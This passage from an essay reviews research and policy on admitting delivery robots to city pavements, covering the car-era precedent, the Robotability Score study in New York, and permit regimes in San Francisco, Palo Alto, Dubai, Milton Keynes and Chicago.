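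Kovacic and colleagues quote the roboticists Laura Major and Julie Shah, who argue that robots will operate safely in public if people "make space for them – literally", and who suggest digital signposts and barcodes to guide the robots. Amazon's warehouse robots already navigate in a similar way, using patterns taped to the floor. Unlike warehouse aisles, though, public spaces are also where people meet friends and sell fruit.

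### How far the history of the car applies

Nagenborg cites how European cities made room for cars. After the Second World War, planners in many cities widened streets, built new roads through old districts and sent pedestrians into underpasses. West German planners called their goal the "car-friendly city", after a 1959 book by the architect Hans Bernhard Reichow. Since the 1970s, many countries have tried to return some of that space to pedestrians.

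American cities allowed cars on their streets before they had rules for them. Moe and Andrews recall that early drivers had no stop signs, lane lines or speed limits, and that a Georgia court classed cars with "ferocious animals". The rules of the road took decades to work out, and about 40,000 Americans still die in traffic every year.

Small pavement robots are much less dangerous than cars. The delivery robots in Milton Keynes weigh about 27 kilograms and travel at 6 kilometres an hour. Cities also don't have to demolish anything to make room for them. A council that regrets admitting them can withdraw the permits, whereas removing an urban motorway means paying to tear it down.

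The comparison works better for how people lose a space. Cars took over the roadway and left pedestrians the pavement, which the campaign group Walk San Francisco calls "our refuge as pedestrians". Delivery robots are now moving onto the pavement too. In Chicago, people were already stepping aside for them before there was any rule about who should yield.

Cars also helped to create the places that suit robots best. According to While, Marvin and Kovacic (2020), in *Urban robotic experimentation*, suburbs around San Francisco could admit robots more easily than the city could because they had wide pavements, few pedestrians and streets laid out for cars. In Milton Keynes, robots travel on the "Redways", paths that keep pedestrians and cyclists apart from traffic. Robots in these places use space that earlier planners set aside. A dense old centre would have to change more to suit them.

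The history of the car is therefore a strong precedent for self-driving cars, which may need signals and lanes, but a weak one for a handful of delivery robots. It becomes more relevant as delivery fleets grow, because a council finds it harder to withdraw a permit once shops and customers rely on the robots.

### The case for a robot-friendly city

*Robot-Friendly Cities* (Loke, 2019) describes a robot-friendly city as one where people and robots share public spaces peacefully and society accepts this as normal. Loke, a computer scientist, hopes for convenience, efficiency and better access for people who need help. He mentions robotic wheelchairs and machines that help elderly people get about.

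Access is the best of these reasons. A person in a robotic wheelchair is a pedestrian and has a stronger claim to the pavement than a takeaway company. Robotic wheelchairs and delivery robots can both use kerb ramps, but a delivery robot waiting at the bottom of a ramp blocks the people the city built it for. The city can avoid this conflict only if it distinguishes between robots by what they do and for whom.

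Separate lanes might also make robots safer, for much the same reason that cycle lanes protect cyclists. Whether pedestrians should welcome a robot lane depends on whose space it takes. They lose little if the city removes parked cars to make room, but if it narrows the pavement, they give up walking space for a service that most of them may not use.

Loke wants robots to coordinate with one another and does not ask cities to rebuild their streets. Delivery robots would plan their routes around one another and around cleaning robots. They might download routes from a shared platform and pick up local rules of behavior as they move between districts. He also suggests licensing robots and making each one identifiable. A cleaning robot should keep to its permitted hours and slow down or stop for pedestrians, even if the job takes longer.

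These proposals mostly adapt robots to cities, which is what Nagenborg wants. Loke adds that people might have to be polite to robots, or at least not take advantage of them. His main remedy, coordination, can keep ten robots from crowding onto one corner, but somebody still has to decide whether ten robots are too many. His short paper gives no estimate of how much anyone would gain.

### A score for New York's pavements

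Franchi, Parreira and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what suits a robot in *The Robotability Score*. They interviewed ten experts and settled on 24 features that affect a wheeled robot on a pavement, such as the pavement's width and surface, the wireless signal and the number of pedestrians. They then showed random pairs of these features to 47 people, about 40 of them roboticists, and asked which feature in each pair mattered more for getting a robot around.

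To turn these choices into weights, the researchers divided the number of times people chose the first feature in each pair by the number of times they chose the second. They put the ratios in a 24-by-24 table and calculated its principal eigenvector, a list of 24 numbers in which a feature ranks highly if people preferred it to other high-ranking features. They then scaled the numbers to add up to 1. Pedestrian density has the largest weight, 0.111. Density, pedestrian flow and the purpose for which people are out walking together account for 28% of the total.

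The score R for a point on the pavement is then a sum over all the features:

R = p₁w₁x₁ + p₂w₂x₂ + … + pₙwₙxₙ

Here x is the feature's value at that point, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and w is its weight. The sign p is +1 if the feature helps a robot and −1 if it hinders one. For New York, Franchi and colleagues dropped five features and recalculated the weights, which gave pedestrian density a weight of 0.147 and pavement width 0.079. A street with the densest crowd in the city therefore scores 0.147 points lower than it would with the emptiest pavement, and having the widest pavement instead of the narrowest offsets only about half of that.

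The team calculated the score for 1.9 million locations, using city records and 7.6 million dashcam images from August 2023. The best area scored three times as high as the worst. About a year later, they took a robotic rubbish bin to four places during the afternoon rush, two with scores in the top tenth and two in the bottom tenth. Operators steered it with a joystick. In Elmhurst, a residential part of Queens, they met only two groups of people while circling a block. At Herald Square in Manhattan, pedestrians surrounded the robot and the operators repeatedly lost sight of it.

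This was an easy test, because anyone who knows New York could have predicted that Herald Square would be harder. The researchers didn't try places with middling scores, where a prediction would be more useful, and they relied on the operators' impressions. Because the robot was remote-controlled, the test also provided little evidence about features like GPS signal and digital maps, which matter most when a robot navigates by itself. The weights are uncertain too. The survey produced 1,587 answers for 276 possible pairs, fewer than six per pair on average. In about 30% of the three-way comparisons, the group's preferences were circular, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A. Only three planners and two accessibility experts took part.

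The low scores are more interesting for Nagenborg's argument than the high ones. Herald Square and Jackson Heights, the other difficult place, scored badly because they were full of people, shop displays and street vendors. Young would count much of this as the variety that draws people into a city. An official who wanted to raise Jackson Heights' score could start by removing the vendors and benches, then raise it a little more by adding surveillance cameras.

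Franchi and colleagues write that the score is not a tool for robot-first planning, and experts with a background in planning had stressed the same point in the interviews. A city could also use the map to keep robots off the lowest-scoring streets. But a high score doesn't show that residents want robots. The researchers intended to include local attitudes, with a weight of 0.032, but left them out of the New York calculation because they had no data.

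### From what "we" want to who decides

In his talk abstract, Nagenborg asks what kind of city "we" want without specifying who "we" are. He argues more about what makes a city good and just than about who should have the power to admit a robot. But he cites the political philosopher Daniel Weinstock, who asks in "Self-Determination for (Some) Cities?" whether some cities have a claim to govern themselves, as nations do. If so, a national government or a state legislature would need a good reason to overrule a city about its own pavements. It would still be unclear who inside the city decides, and whether people who commute into it have a say.

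Later writers, most of them geographers and planners, added detail about permits, bans and test zones. Macrorie, Marvin and While (2019), in *Robotics and automation in the city*, set out a city-wide research agenda. They object that most studies examine one technology at a time, such as drones or driverless cars. They want researchers to study how these systems connect, whose abilities they enhance and how they sort people and districts, as well as the potential for responsible urban innovation. A council that makes separate permit decisions about delivery robots and police drones may not notice that deliveries go to one district and surveillance to another.

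### San Francisco, Tokyo and Dubai

Who decides varies a great deal between cities. For their comparison of cities, While and colleagues conducted 40 interviews between 2017 and 2019, 21 of them in California, 14 in Japan and five in Dubai. In San Francisco, small companies looking for places to test their products took the initiative, and the city responded. In Japan, the national government wanted robots to support industry and cope with an ageing population and a shrinking workforce. It set up special test zones in cities other than Tokyo, partly because Tokyo was too complicated, and planned to show off the results at the Tokyo Olympics.

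In Dubai, the government was the main customer for robots. It planned to automate a quarter of the police force by 2030 if trials went well, under the slogan "policing without police officers". Some of the robots did much less, such as five at the electricity and water authority that only explained to customers how to use a new service platform.

While and colleagues conclude that it is easier to open up space for robots under an authoritarian government, or inside an enclave that somebody already controls. Easy admission of robots is therefore a poor sign that the public has consented. The researchers found little debate in any of the three cities about who would gain or lose power. Their evidence on Dubai is thin, since they interviewed only five people there, all planners, developers or engineers, but the contrast with San Francisco is large enough to hold despite this.

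### Strict and permissive rules in California

In autumn 2016, Walk San Francisco warned Norman Yee, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, about a delivery robot in nearby Redwood City. His office was too busy to act. About five months later, the office learned from a blog that a robot was already on San Francisco's pavements. Erica Maybaum, who dealt with the matter, told Kovacic and colleagues that she had called the public works department, the transport agency, the police and the local supervisor, and that none of them knew about the robot.

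Yee proposed a ban in 2017. *Urban robotic experimentation* describes San Francisco as having banned street robots that year, but the later study by the same three researchers shows that the city chose permits instead. Each company could run three robots, with no more than nine citywide, and only in industrial zones. Detailed rules in 2018 set a top speed of 3 miles an hour and required a human operator within 30 feet. No company applied at first, which is not surprising, because a company that pays someone to walk beside each robot saves little on couriers. Postmates later obtained a permit but did not keep its robots in the city.

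Palo Alto was more accommodating. Its council agreed when Starship, which makes delivery robots, asked for longer permits, more areas to operate in and a speed limit of 5 miles an hour instead of 2.4. But it required operators to report serious collisions within 24 hours and to carry at least $2 million of insurance, which only well-funded companies could easily afford. Kovacic and colleagues observe that rules a council writes with one company tend to suit that company's robot, and that other councils then copy them.

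In 2018 San Francisco also brought companies, civic groups and officials together in a working group, which met six times and recommended safety tests, early outreach to residents and a single contact point for new technologies. The model is sensible, but the process begins only when a company has a product to try out, so it skips Nagenborg's question of whether the technology is needed.

The Californian cases show that a city can keep robots out much more easily than it can influence their design. Companies that disliked San Francisco's rules went to university campuses and to towns that asked for less. A small town that demanded a better robot would probably lose the trial. Several cities making the same demands would have more influence. A state would too, but it could also overrule a cautious city.

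### Milton Keynes after the emergency

When Starship first planned robot deliveries, the legal status of unaccompanied robots in cities was unclear. Starship began in Milton Keynes in 2018, in the first British trial of unsupervised delivery robots in public space. It had 30 robots there when the first pandemic lockdown began in March 2020. By August it had about 120, according to *Humans, robots and artificial intelligences reconfiguring urban life in a crisis*. After the restrictions ended, demand and fleet size held steady, and Starship expanded to five other places, with 500 robots across the country.

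This is the best support here for the view that making room for robots can help people who are stuck at home. During the lockdown, delivery without a courier reduced the risk of infection, and the town already had paths the robots could use. But customers have to order by phone app, come out to meet the robot and unlock it, so the service is of little use to anyone who can't reach the front door.

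The emergency also justified expanding the fleet from 30 robots to 120, but that need had passed by the time the expansion became permanent. Steady demand shows that customers still liked the service, but not that other people on the Redways would have agreed to four times as many robots. A review date at the end of the lockdown would have given them a chance to say whether they did.

### Local powers in 2026

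Moe and Andrews think local officials can do a lot with their existing powers. They suggest that officials ask what kind of space a robot occupies, what kind of interactions it creates and what infrastructure it depends on, because the answers help identify rules that already apply. On an American pavement, these include disability law and the commercial permits that cities issue for food carts. The federal government controls the airspace that drones use, but cities can still regulate noise and landing sites. Princeton, Texas, has used such powers to limit the opening hours of drone delivery hubs.

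They recommend three steps that need no new state or federal authority. Cities can use contracts and permits to require incident reports, accessibility audits and limits on the data robots keep. They can name one official contact for incidents and publish a register of authorised robots. They can also publish their permit conditions and the lessons they have learned, so that other cities can use them. Los Angeles already regulates the speed, weight and data sharing of delivery robots.

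This claim is narrower than saying that existing powers are enough. Moe and Andrews acknowledge that nobody has rules for hundreds of robots failing at once, as Waymo's cars did during a blackout in San Francisco, when the company kept one emergency dispatcher on hold for nearly an hour. Two safety experts they cite, Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings, want to require further permits from robotaxi companies once their fleets pass a certain size. San Francisco's limit of nine delivery robots was a crude version of the same idea. It was too low to support a business, but it let the city decide how many robots to allow.

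Toronto, Knoxville and Jackson have banned delivery robots from pavements and cycle lanes. In Chicago, an alderman in one of the 14 pilot neighbourhoods announced in February 2026 that he would block further expansion there after overwhelming feedback from residents. He is elected by those residents and answerable to them, so his decision has a better democratic basis than a company's choice of test site. But he is more likely to hear from residents who are angry about a robot, such as a wheelchair user whose way it has blocked, than from those who quietly depend on one because they can't get to the shops.
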